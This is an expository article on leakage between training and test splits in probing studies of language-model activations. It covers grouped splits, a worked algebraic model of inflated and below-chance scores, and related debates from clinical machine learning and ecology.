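# Leakage between training and test splits in probing studies

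## What a held-out probe score assumes

Leakage between training and test splits occurs when some test examples are related to training examples, so the score no longer shows how well a classifier would do on new material. In probing studies, the classifier is a probe, a small model that researchers fit to a language model's internal activations. A high score on examples outside the probe's training data is the usual evidence that the language model represents something, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a piece of code has a security flaw. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses, including that a good score shows a correlation but leaves open whether the model uses the information. Leakage is a more basic worry because it casts doubt on the score itself.

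### Activations, probes and subspaces

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token at each layer, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation, often a few thousand numbers long. Each row of a probing dataset is one activation with its label (true or false, flawed or safe). The language model stays fixed throughout.

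Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and assigns the positive label when the result, w·x + b, passes a threshold. Logistic regression turns this result into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and adjusts w and b to fit the training labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Such a probe takes little extra compute to run, since the language model computes the activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work on probes for cyber-attack prompts informed a deployment in Google's Gemini.

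The difference-of-means probe computes w without a search, as the average activation of the positive rows minus that of the negative rows. Marks and Tegmark introduced it as "mass-mean probing" in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), working with true and false statements. It also needs a threshold, which *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) puts halfway between the two class averages along w. Logistic regression can arrive at a different direction because it optimises the classification itself. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it can therefore find a better dividing direction when the difference of means separates the classes poorly.

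Some concepts need more than one direction. A subspace fit estimates several directions from data and treats everything they span as the place where the concept sits. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compare five ways of doing this, and they use three separate sets of data: one to fit the subspace, one to train a probe on it, one to test. Their reason is instructive. LEACE, a method for erasing a concept, guarantees that a linear probe will find nothing left to decode, but only on the data that shaped the subspace. On unseen data some of the concept came back. For speaker identity in a speech model, none of the five estimators found a subspace that held the concept well once the test speakers were new. A subspace fit is a training step like any other, and its data need the same separation from the test. (Naowarat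 and colleagues call the information left outside a subspace "leakage", which is a different thing from leakage between splits.)

### What the score estimates

In the simplest evaluation, the researcher trains the probe on some of the rows, the training set, and then uses it to label the rest, the test set. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the rows into k parts, called folds, and trains k probes, each on all the folds but one. Each probe then labels the fold it wasn't trained on, so every row is used for testing once.

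Accuracy is the share of test rows that get the right label. It depends on the threshold and on the mix of classes. If nine rows in ten are negative, a probe that labels every row negative scores 0.9. For that reason, many studies report AUROC, which *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes as the chance that a random positive test row scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

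Neither number is of much interest as a fact about the particular test rows. It stands in for performance on rows that nobody has collected yet. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, write the target as an expected loss,

R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))],

where f is the fitted classifier, X and Y are the input and label of a row drawn from the population of interest, and L is the cost of a wrong answer. If L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, R is the error rate in that population. Nobody can observe R, so researchers average L over the test rows instead. That average is a fair estimate of R when the test rows come from the population in question and come independently of the training rows. Dependence among the test rows alone would leave the average correct and make it less precise. Dependence between test rows and training rows changes what the average is an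 estimate of.

### One hundred questions in six wordings

A probing dataset might contain 100 yes-or-no questions, each written in six wordings. That gives 600 activations, each labeled by whether the right answer is yes. A row-level split shuffles the 600 rows and divides them into five folds of 120, without regard to which question each row came from.

Every test row has five siblings, the other wordings of its question, and on average four of the five are in the training set. The chance that none are is about 3 in 10,000. The chance that any of the 100 questions has all six wordings in the same fold is about 3 in 100, so in nearly every shuffle, every test row has at least one sibling in training.

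We can treat each activation as the sum of two parts, one from the question and one from the wording. In this split, the question part of each test row already appears in about four labeled training rows. The score therefore estimates performance on new wordings of familiar questions. Whether it overestimates or underestimates performance on new questions depends on how the labels are distributed within each family. A grouped split assigns whole questions, 80 to training and 20 to test. The row counts are still 480 and 120, but every test question is new to the probe.

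Repeating the row-level split fifty times with fresh shuffles would not help because, as Baygin and colleagues point out, repetition makes an estimate more stable without changing what it estimates. They also count 600 short stretches of brain recording from 30 people as 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. By the same reasoning, the 600 rows here count as 100 independent units, one for each question.

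### Five kinds of cluster

A source is something from which several rows derive, such as the question in this example. Rows that share a source form a cluster. Five kinds of cluster are common in probing studies.

Paraphrase families are the closest to the example. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the language of a problem from the activations, using 250 school maths problems, each in eleven languages. They kept all eleven versions of a problem in the same fold and used a different set of problems to obtain the language subspaces they were testing.

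Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on pairs of Python functions, one from before a security fix and one from after. The two functions in a pair can have almost the same text but opposite labels, and other functions from the same project may share names and coding style with both. Wiryadi kept each repository entirely on one side of the main split, and did the same in the folds used to choose the layer.

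An AI agent's run produces a trajectory, a record of many steps, and each step can supply a row of data. Successive steps share a task and most of a transcript. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) treats each task as a cluster. It divides 96 tasks into five folds and keeps all of a task's steps, under all experimental conditions, in the same fold.

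Posts by the same user also tend to be similar. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), which studies concept erasure on posts labelled for helpfulness, keeps all of a user's posts in the same split, whether training, validation or test. Otherwise a method could do well by recognising the writer.

A benchmark template is fixed wording or layout into which the benchmark's makers insert varying content. Templates are easier to overlook because items built from the same one can look different. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses short stories about blame in eight scenario types, such as a company or a laboratory, and holds out one whole type at a time for testing, including every narrative variant and every question about the characters.

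Clusters can also sit inside larger clusters. *AgentDrift* (2026), a dataset of agent runs attacked with injected instructions, places each of its 12,536 trajectories in only one of three parts. But the runs share tasks, and every task template occurs in all three parts. The split is therefore grouped by trajectory but not by task, and the paper acknowledges that it measures generalisation to new trajectories, not to new tasks.

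### Leakage, confounds and contamination

Two other problems often go under the name of leakage, and a grouped split cures neither.

A confound is a property that correlates with the label in both the training and test data. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) compares vulnerable functions with their patched versions. The patched version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, since fixes tend to add code, so a rule that calls the shorter function vulnerable is right 87.5% of the time. Keeping both members of each pair in the same fold doesn't remove this confound, because the rule works in every fold. Length doesn't fully explain the probes' scores, since they still reached a median of 0.78 on pairs of nearly equal length. But on the 125 pairs where the patch had removed code, the median fell to 0.55, close to chance. Splitting the data differently would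 not have revealed this drop, which showed up only when those pairs were examined separately.

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026), which also studies vulnerable code, addresses the two problems separately. It keeps both members of a pair in the same cross-validation fold to prevent leakage, and subtracts one member's activation from the other's to cancel whatever the two share through their commit.

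Belinkov distinguishes the dataset used to train the original model from the dataset used to train and test the probe. Pretraining contamination concerns the first. If a benchmark question was in the language model's training text, the model's activations may reflect recall of a known answer, whichever fold the question is in. Splitting the probing dataset differently cannot fix this, so researchers have to test for contamination separately, and those tests can also be confounded. *Leak It* (2026) tests for memorised documents using models trained on the Pile, a public text collection, with known members from its training part and non-members from its official test part. It draws no conclusions from WikiMIA, another common test set, because the members describe events from before a cutoff date and the non-members describe events after it, so a method can tell them apart by surface features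 of the text without detecting memorisation.

### Where the problem sits among other kinds of leakage

The standard map of these errors comes from Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They gathered reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers, and sorted the errors into eight types under three headings:

| Heading | Types |
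|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | no test set; preprocessing on both sets together; feature selection on both sets together; duplicates |
| Illegitimate features | one type, with no subdivisions |
| Test set not from the distribution of scientific interest | training on data from after the test period; nonindependence between training and test samples; sampling bias |

Related rows on both sides of a split count as nonindependence. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested on other tissue images from the patients in its training set. Exact copies count as duplicates, which also occur in probing studies. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) traced perfect scores in a control that should have shown nothing to identical activation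 vectors in different folds.

Grouping does not prevent leakage from illegitimate features. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) simulated 40 patients with three measurements each and kept every patient in one fold. With predictors that were mostly noise, AUROC was 0.54. It rose to 0.92 when Korkmaz added a feature computed from the labels and kept the same folds.

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly, as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from data collection, sampling or processing. Under that definition, the length rule for patched code arguably counts as leakage too, which may be why probing papers use the word for such different things. Pretraining contamination fits the definition less well, because a probe depends on a second model with its own training history.

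They count nonindependence as leakage "unless the scientific claim is about a distribution that has the same dependence structure." This exception matters more for probing than the rest of their account. A row-level split of the 600 rows is a fair test of a claim about new wordings of those 100 questions, but a bad test of a claim about new questions. The right split therefore depends on the claim, and probing papers make several kinds of claim, often without stating which. There are four views on what to hold out.

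Some researchers consider a random split of rows sufficient when the aim is only to show that information is present. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) splits 20,000 rows this way to show that a position can be decoded, and states that the result does not measure generalisation to new episodes. A stricter approach is to hold out whole sources, as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does by keeping all attempts at a problem in one fold. Others want whole datasets held out, because a new question from the same benchmark is still too similar to the training questions. Kramár and colleagues take a similar approach, using only test sets that differ in distribution from the training data. Still others argue that holding out anything new is premature while the data give the label away, and that researchers should first redesign the prompts and baselines. Garg (2026),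 in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared four influential probing results with what the input text alone could predict. Some of the claims held up, and the text largely explained the others.

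## How related examples raise or lower a probe's test score

The choice between these views matters more if related rows in the training set greatly change a test row's score. A small algebraic model illustrates whether they raise or lower the score, and roughly by how much, though real activations are messier.

### What siblings add to the score

Write each activation as

x = y·s + c + e,

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and s is the direction in which the concept moves the activation. The cluster vector c is the same for every row from one source, and e is noise that differs from row to row. In the example of 100 questions in six wordings, c is the question part and e is the wording part. Assume that the two labels are equally common, that the rows average to zero, and that c and e point in random directions unconnected with the label.

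With n training rows, the difference-of-means probe is, apart from a factor of two,

w = (1/n)·Σ yᵢxᵢ.

It labels a test row x₀ positive when w·x₀ is above zero, so it is right whenever y₀(w·x₀) is above zero. Putting in the formula for w gives

y₀(w·x₀) = (1/n)·Σ y₀yᵢ(xᵢ·x₀).

Each training row contributes its similarity to the test row, measured by the inner product xᵢ·x₀, with a plus sign if the two labels agree and a minus sign if they differ.

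Now set s = 0, so that the activations contain nothing about the concept. The product of the test row with an unrelated training row is negative as often as positive, and averages zero. A sibling has the same c, so its product with the test row averages |c|², the squared length of c. Suppose A of the test row's siblings in training have its label and D have the other label. The whole sum then averages

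(|c|²/n)·(A − D).

Five paraphrases with the same answer make A − D equal to 5, and this leakage pushes the probe towards the right label even though it has learned nothing about the concept. In a grouped split, A and D are both zero, so the probe scores 50%, which is the correct score for such a probe.

### How large the leak is

The push matters only relative to the random variation in the score. If every row has unit length and ρ = |c|² is the cluster's share of the row, two siblings have a similarity of about ρ. If each cluster also has m training rows, all with the same label as its test row, the leak is mρ/n.

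One cluster contributes m·c plus m separate noise vectors to the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, with a plus or minus sign in front. The squared length of that contribution is m²ρ + m(1−ρ), or m(1 + (m−1)ρ). There are n/m clusters pointing in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up to n(1 + (m−1)ρ). In d dimensions, the inner product of a vector of length L with a random unit vector has a standard deviation of L/√d. The probe's score therefore varies with a standard deviation of (1/n)·√(n(1 + (m−1)ρ)/d), and the leak measured in standard deviations is

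z = mρ·√(d / (n(1 + (m−1)ρ))).

The accuracy is Φ(z), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. (The derivation ignores the noise in the test row's own cluster, which is negligible when there are hundreds of clusters.)

The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. If siblings share nothing, ρ is 0 and the accuracy is 50%. If ρ and m are both 1, every test row is an exact copy of one training row, and z is √(d/n), the same value as for a difference-of-means probe tested on its own training rows when the labels are random.

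Suppose a dataset has 400 questions in six wordings each, with five wordings of every question in the training set and the sixth in the test set. Then m is 5 and n is 2,000. If half of each row belongs to the question, ρ is 0.5 and z = 2.5·√(d/6,000). With d = 4,096, a typical length for an activation, z is 2.07 and the probe scores 98% even with no concept signal. With d = 200, z is 0.46 and the accuracy is 68%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.74.

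The same formula covers other cases, again with s = 0:

| Data | Training rows | ρ | Accuracy at d = 4,096 | Accuracy at d = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, five same-label siblings in training | 2,000 | 0.5 | 98% | 68% |
| 400 questions, one same-label sibling in training | 400 | 0.5 | 95% | 64% |
| 100 questions, five same-label siblings in training | 500 | 0.5 | over 99.9% | 82% |
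| 400 matched pairs, one opposite-label partner in training | 400 | 0.9 | 0.2% | 26% |
| Any of these with whole clusters held out | varies | either | 50% | 50% |

Removing some of the paraphrases helps little. With 400 questions and d = 200, going from five siblings to one lowers the accuracy only from 68% to 64%, and adding unlimited wordings would raise it only to 69%. The number of questions matters more, because each new question adds noise to w without adding to the leak for the others.

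A real concept signal adds |s|² to the same sum. In the first row of the table, the leak is 0.00125. If |s|² were also 0.00125, the probe would score about 63% on new questions at d = 200 but 75% on siblings, so leakage would make a modest result look respectable. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that siblings in training inflated results in its earlier versions. When the concept is very strong, both scores are close to 100% and the leak makes little difference.

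The leak can inflate other probes' scores more than the difference-of-means probe's. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training row, would almost always pick a sibling in this model and score close to 100% even at d = 200. A label-shuffling test does not reliably expose the leak, because shuffling row by row also destroys the agreement among siblings' labels.

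### Why the dimension is usually smaller than it looks

The gap between 98% and 68% comes entirely from the value of d. In the derivation, d enters only through the assumption that the similarity of two unrelated rows has a variance of 1/d. That is true if the activations vary equally in all directions, which they don't.

Principal components are the uncorrelated directions along which data vary most, in descending order. Let λⱼ be the share of the total variance along component j, so that the shares add up to 1. The similarity of two unrelated rows then has a variance of Σλⱼ², and the number to put into the formula is the effective dimension,

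d_eff = 1/Σλⱼ².

The effective dimension is 1/Σλⱼ², where λⱼ is the share of the variance along direction j. It equals the number of coordinates only when all the shares are equal. If one direction accounts for 10% of the variance, Σλⱼ² is at least 0.01, so the effective dimension is at most 100, however many coordinates the activation has.

Some evidence suggests that real activations are concentrated like this. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied probes for gender, race, religion and age in six language models. They found that a few strong directions unrelated to the signal dominated the variance. They also estimated an intrinsic dimension (the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally) of about 4 to 7. This is a different quantity from d_eff, so it can't go directly into the formula. Their sentences also came from a grid of templates,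 which probably keeps the estimate low.

Another result may have the same cause. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) scored two small groups of model-written claims along 1,000 random directions in the last layer. The middle 95% of the AUROCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91. Yen suspects that high-variance directions happen to separate the groups, but did not test this.

The effect also depends on the type of probe. Linear discriminant analysis rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance before it compares the class averages, which raises the effective dimension back towards the nominal one. Logistic regression with a light penalty can also use low-variance directions. For these probes, 68% may underestimate the damage, even on the same activations.

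### When siblings have the opposite label

In a matched pair, such as a function before and after a security fix, the two rows are nearly identical but have different labels. If one row is in the test set and the other is in the training set, A is 0 and D is 1. The leak is −ρ/n, and z = −ρ·√(d/n). For the 400 pairs in the table, with ρ = 0.9 and d = 200, z is −0.64 and the accuracy falls to 26%. If all five siblings in the first example had the opposite label to the test row, the 98% accuracy would become 2% and the 68% accuracy would become 32%.

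When matched pairs are divided between training and test, a probe can score 26% on the test set but 50% on new pairs. Reversing its answers would give 74% on that test set but still 50% on new pairs, so the low score doesn't show that the probe has learned the concept backwards. With a row-level split of matched question prompts, Yen got 24.4% at one layer, compared with 56% when both versions of a prompt stayed together.

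Whether leakage raises or lowers a probe's test score depends on the input vectors as well as the labels. Suppose a probe is trained on the difference between two replies, Δ, labelled positive, and the test split contains the reversed difference, −Δ, labelled negative. A probe with no constant term that has fitted Δ correctly will also get −Δ right, because reversing the difference flips both the probe's output and the correct label. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, withdrew an inflated score of this kind, along with a below-chance score from single replies in the same pairs.

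Matched pairs help when both members are in the training set. The members have opposite labels, so the cluster vector they share cancels in Σ yᵢxᵢ, which reduces the sum's squared noise length from n to n(1−ρ). At ρ = 0.9, this is a tenth of the value for the same number of unrelated rows. Keeping each pair in the same split therefore removes the leak and also gives a less noisy direction.

### Balanced sets that become unbalanced when split

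Scores can fall below 50% without any matched pairs. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and a random split puts 80% of all rows in training. For any true statement in the test set, the other nine statements about India are four true and five false, so the training set contains on average 3.2 true ones and 4 false ones. A − D therefore averages −0.8, and by symmetry the same holds for a false test statement. This happens because when a topic has equal numbers of true and false statements, an excess of one label in the training set leaves an equal excess of the other in the test set.

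The −0.8 figure is the same for a balanced topic of any size. The resulting drop is smaller than for matched pairs, because the topic share ρ is usually lower and the number of siblings varies by chance. For 250 topics of ten statements each, with ρ = 0.5, the model gives about 44% at d = 200 and 31% at d = 4,096.

The LessWrong forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* examines whether models linearly represent the XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. Its probes used about 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones, with a random 80/20 split, and some scored well below 50%. A commenter objected that this should not happen with large, independent samples, because a probe with only noise to learn from should at worst predict the more common label.

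The post's author concluded that splitting a small balanced set makes the two parts dependent, and thought this was enough to explain the scores. The scores did not recur in a rerun on 10,000 generated texts. That fits the explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, because the rerun also used different text and features. Another suggestion was to draw both the training and test sets from the full data with replacement, so that an excess in one would no longer force a deficit in the other, though some rows would appear in both.

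Balancing the labels within each context also limits how much leakage can raise a score. Hai and Li paired each sentence context in their grid with markers for both groups, such as "man" and "woman", so the context alone doesn't predict the label. AUROC was at most 0.011 higher with random folds than with folds grouped by context. They warn that text collected in the wild isn't guaranteed to have this balance.

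### Counterbalancing can fail under cross-validation

A test score can be wrong even when whole groups of related examples are held out. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers on brain activity much as probing studies do on activations.

An experiment has four scanning runs. In each run a participant sees condition A and condition B once, and the researcher wants to know whether brain activity differs between them. The order might matter, so A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, a standard precaution called counterbalancing. Suppose the conditions have no effect at all, and the measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial:

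| Run | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 10 | B, 20 |
| 2 | A, 10 | B, 20 |
| 3 | B, 10 | A, 20 |
| 4 | B, 10 | A, 20 |

Over all four runs, A and B both average 15, so a t-test, which compares the averages, correctly finds no difference. When run 1 is held out, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the remaining runs, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens in every fold, and the accuracy is 0%.

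The arithmetic is the same as for the statements about India. First trials are balanced between A and B over the whole experiment, but removing one A leaves one A and two Bs in training. Grouping by run does not help here because the related rows are in different runs. Görgen and colleagues call this a design–analysis mismatch, because counterbalancing works for the whole dataset, but cross-validation never uses the whole dataset at once. A probing study could have the same problem if it alternated the position of the correct answer across questions and then held out one question at a time.

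One remedy is to choose the order at random for each run. This gives 50% on average, but the result of any single four-run experiment is always 0%, 75% or 100%. A better remedy is to hold out one run of each order together, which balances both the training and test sets and gives exactly 50% every time.

The problem also appeared in real scans from 17 participants with six runs each. Trial order was easy to decode, and counterbalancing with one run held out produced accuracies significantly below chance. Balancing the order in each training set removed these below-chance results. If the data are noisy, more runs bring the score closer to chance, but they also make a small deviation easier to mistake for a real effect. In the noise-free example, the score stays at 0% regardless of the number of runs.

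An even simpler case, which Görgen and colleagues take from earlier work by Kohavi, uses no features. The dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative rows. Each row is held out in turn, and the classifier predicts whichever label is more common in the remaining rows. Holding out a positive row leaves a majority of negatives, and vice versa, so every prediction is wrong. A probe that has found no signal can fail in much the same way, because its constant term can favor the majority label in training.

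To catch such errors, Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the design variables. In their example, they replaced the brain measurements with the trial number and again got 0%, which indicated that the order of the conditions was the cause. A t-test on reaction times, the more common check, would not have detected the problem. Researchers could run the same analysis in a probing study by replacing the activations with the answer position or template number.

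### Leakage into subspaces

A subspace fit can pick up clusters without using the labels. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, and siblings create variance along whatever they share. In a cluster of m training rows, the shared direction accounts for 1 + (m−1)ρ units of squared length, and each of the other directions the cluster spans accounts for 1−ρ. With five siblings and ρ = 0.5, these values are 3 and 0.5. If nothing else in the data is stronger, the leading 400 components of the 400-question dataset will mostly line up with the 400 questions.

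Testing the subspace on new wordings of the training questions makes it look better than it is. At d = 4,096, the subspace spanned by the averages of 400 questions captures about 47% of the squared length of a row from a new wording of one of those questions. For a row from a new question, it captures about 10%, the same as 400 random directions would. A researcher who checked only the new wordings might conclude that the model represents this material in a compact subspace that generalises well.

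Supervised methods use the labels to choose directions, and each of these directions can pick up the same leak as w. Hai and Li show how large the error can be when the same rows are used to choose a direction and to measure the separation between two classes along it. Separation here is the distance between the class averages in units of within-class spread. For simulated data with 768 dimensions, 300 rows and no difference between the classes, the ordinary estimate was 3.24. Under their model of two bell-shaped classes, that would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.99.

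Cross-fitting, which estimates the difference separately on two halves of the data and combines the results, brought the estimate down to 0.50. But it relies on the halves being independent. If siblings are in both, the halves share cluster vectors, and some of the false separation returns.

For concept removal, the leak makes the removal look more thorough than it is. Take the 400 questions again, with a concept whose squared length is 1% of a row's. A researcher estimates w from the 2,000 training rows and removes that one direction from every activation. The estimate is slightly off, and the squared length of the error is (1 + (m−1)ρ)/n, or 0.0015. On new questions, the share of the squared difference between the class averages that survives is

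0.0015 / (0.01 + 0.0015) ≈ 13%.

When the test rows are new wordings of the old questions, they contain the same cluster vectors as the training rows, so most of the error in w doesn't count as error. Only the wording noise does, and its squared length is (1−ρ)/n, or 0.00025. Ignoring sampling error in the check itself, a removal that leaves 13% of the difference on new questions would appear to leave about 2% on new wordings. Methods such as LEACE use a more refined projection, but they also estimate it from data.

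### Preprocessing with and without labels

Some uses of test rows before the test are less harmful than others. A scaler subtracts the mean of each coordinate and divides by its standard deviation. If a researcher fits it on all rows, including test rows, it makes the same small adjustment to every row and passes on no labels. Fitting principal components on all rows is a little riskier because it can preserve directions that belong to test clusters. In a grouped split, though, the probe has no training labels for those clusters, so it can't gain from them directly. The practice is still hard to defend when the claim is about the components themselves, such as how much variance they capture in new data.

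Using test labels to choose directions is much worse. Suppose a researcher computes w from all 2,000 rows of an unclustered dataset with no concept signal, then tests a probe along w on some of those rows. Every test row is its own training sibling, with ρ = 1. By the formula above, the accuracy is 62% at d = 200 and 92% at d = 4,096. Fitting a new threshold or a second probe on the training rows alone doesn't fix this, because w still depends on the test labels. Picking the component that best separates the test classes causes the same problem.

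A step can also use the labels in a way that is easy to miss. In another example from Görgen and colleagues, participants pressed a button with the left or right hand, and each run's data were reduced to an average of 12 left presses and an average of 3 right presses. Averaging more trials reduces the spread without changing the expected value, and a linear classifier can exploit a difference in spread. When they ran the same analysis on pure noise 10,000 times, 33% of the results were significant at the 5% level, compared with 5.4% when the numbers of presses were equal. Averaging activations over more tokens for one class than for the other could have the same effect on a probe.

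## The case for splitting at random by row

A probe can score higher on a test row when the training set includes labelled rows from the same source, but it may have the same advantage in use. Suppose a company runs a probe on its customers' messages to flag attempted fraud, and its staff have labelled past messages from nearly every customer. Most new messages will come from people whose topics and phrasing are already in the training data. Holding out whole customers would instead measure how well the probe does on customers it wasn't trained on, which is usually harder. On this view, the split should match the conditions in which the probe is claimed to work, with test rows related to training rows as future rows will be. When future rows will come from familiar sources, a row-level split comes closer to those conditions than a grouped one.

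Let π be the share of future rows that come from sources in the training set. The expected error is

R = π·R_known + (1 − π)·R_new,

where R_known is the error on those sources and R_new the error on all others. A row-level split roughly estimates R_known if each source has several rows, and a grouped split estimates R_new. Take invented error rates of 3% for known customers and 15% for new ones, with 90% of messages from known customers. The company should expect an error of 4.2%. The row-level split is too optimistic by 1.2 points, while the grouped split is too pessimistic by 10.8.

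Clinical researchers and ecologists have argued for years over the same choice of split, and in some experiments they compared the error estimate from each split with a known true error.

### The dispute over patients

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, also hold that the split should depend on the claim, but they use this principle to argue against row-level splits. They studied classifiers that detect disease from phone or wearable-sensor data, with many records per person. To show that a classifier can diagnose new people, they argue, a study must hold out whole people, and to show that it works at another clinic, the study must hold out whole clinics. To test forecasts of a known patient's disease, a study can train on that patient's earlier records and test on later ones.

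Their example has four people who each walk at a constant speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed predicts the disease poorly here, and holding out whole people gives an accuracy of about 50%. If each person has ten records and the data are split by row, the classifier can label a record at 0.4 m/s using nine others at exactly that speed, all from the same healthy person. Accuracy rises to 100% because speed identifies the person.

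Saeb and colleagues then compared the splits on recordings from 30 people who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. Each of the 10,299 records covered 2.56 seconds and had 561 features. They trained a random forest to identify the activity. When they held out whole people and used two folds, the error fell from 27% with two people to 9% with thirty. Using thirty folds reduced it to about 7%. When they split by row, the error was about 2% regardless of the number of people or folds.

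An error estimate of 2% is far too low for new people. But all the participants did all six activities, so knowing who someone is doesn't reveal the activity. Part of the gain probably comes from labelled examples of how the same person walks or climbs stairs, and an app whose owner recorded a few such examples would have the same advantage. Another part may come from neighbouring seconds of the same walk, which the app would not have. The true error for an owner who has recorded examples could well lie between the two figures.

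Saeb's group used a simulation to check the estimates against a true error. Each feature value combined a disease effect, an offset for the person and variation between records, much like s, c and e in the model of activations. They simulated between 4 and 32 people, half of them ill, with 100 records each, and measured the true error by testing the trained classifiers on ten more simulated people. Holding out whole people gave an error close to the true one. The error from splitting by row was much too low, especially with few people, and still too low with 32.

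They also reviewed 62 published studies and found that 28 (45%) had split by row. Among the 47 studies with usable accuracies, the median error was 5.6% for splits by row and 13.0% for splits by person. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, since the two groups of studies may also have differed in task difficulty.

### Little's objections

The journal published the reviewers' views alongside the article. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) combines separate comments by Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux with a response from Saeb's group.

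Little questioned the statistical argument for holding out people. Suppose each record is produced by picking a person at random, then drawing a value from that person's own distribution. Records from one person resemble each other, but every record is an independent draw from the same mixture. A random division therefore gives training and test sets with the same distribution. Holding out a person removes one component of the mixture from the training set and makes it the whole test set. The classifier may then fail because the training data lack a pattern needed to classify the test records, and Little thought this could explain Saeb's results as well as leakage could.

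Little's evidence came from speech tests of people with Parkinson's disease. For one feature, every person's values had a significantly different distribution from everyone else's. Yet successive values from the same person were almost uncorrelated, with a mean absolute correlation of 0.06. Little concluded that records from one person are effectively independent, which would remove the main reason for keeping them on the same side of the split.

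That conclusion doesn't hold when the goal is to generalize to new people. A correlation within one person compares each value with that person's own average, which removes anything all their records share. In the notation used for activations, it can detect a link between successive noise terms e but not the shared vector c. The correlation would be near zero even if c made up 90% of every row. A large c would produce Little's other finding, that each person has a distinct distribution.

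The mixture model fits when future records come from the same people in the same proportions. Varoquaux formally distinguished two cases. If the classifier must work on new people, the target is the error averaged over people, and all of a person's records belong on one side of the split. If it will have a person's past records, the target is the error given that person, and their records belong on both sides.

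Saeb's group replied that diagnosis clearly falls under the first case. They wrote that one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from nose length with a row-level split of a small sample. They added that a random split is wrong even for known patients, because it trains the classifier on records from after the prediction.

The row-level score of 100% in the walking example is correct as an estimate for those four people, but nobody needs the prediction, because anyone with a labelled record from a person already has that person's diagnosis. A score on sources seen in training is useful only if the label can change within a source, which is true of a person's activity but usually not of a chronic disease.

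Little's concern about small, varied samples is harder to dismiss. When a study has few people and they differ greatly, the score depends heavily on who is in the test set. Baygin and colleagues also warn of high variance in this case. Error depends on the number of people in the training set too. In the smartphone data, it was 27% when the classifier learned from one person and about 7% when it learned from 29. Varoquaux advised against leaving out one unit at a time and recommended repeated splits with 10% to 20% of the data in the test set.

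Little suggested running both splits and treating an unexpected gap between the scores as a sign that the classifier relies on identity. The researcher should then fix that confound instead of changing the split. Some datasets show hardly any gap, as with Hai and Li's balanced sentences. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation predicts long term survival in Gottingen minipigs* (2021) goes further and calls running both splits best practice, because one overestimates performance and the other underestimates it. The study has three blood samples from each of 24 animals and holds out two animals at a time. But each animal has only one survival outcome, so predicting it is of no use when it is already in the training data. Only the score on held-out animals measures how well the classifier would predict survival for a new animal.

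### The dispute over maps

Ecologists have the same problem with nearby sites, which tend to have similar climate and wildlife, so a randomly chosen test site often has close neighbours in the training set. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommend holding out blocks instead. A block can be a region, a period, an individual animal or a branch of an evolutionary tree.

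One case study modelled the habitat choices of 43 female elk in Canada from satellite tracking. The model seemed to perform outstandingly when the recorded positions were split at random. When whole animals were held out, it did notably worse and its results varied more between folds. Keeping elk with overlapping ranges in the same fold did not lower the score further, which suggests that the individual animal was the right unit to split by.

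Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that a higher error estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, and that few studies had checked whether it is. They simulated 100 landscapes of 50 by 50 cells, trained a model on each, and used its average error on the other 99 as its true error. Random folds underestimated this error, while blocks came much closer to it.

They also state that random folds may be fair when a model will only make predictions for the places, periods or individuals in its training data. Splitting by block can remove an entire climate from the training set. The model must then extrapolate beyond its training data, so the test overstates the error for someone who only wants to fill gaps between known sites.

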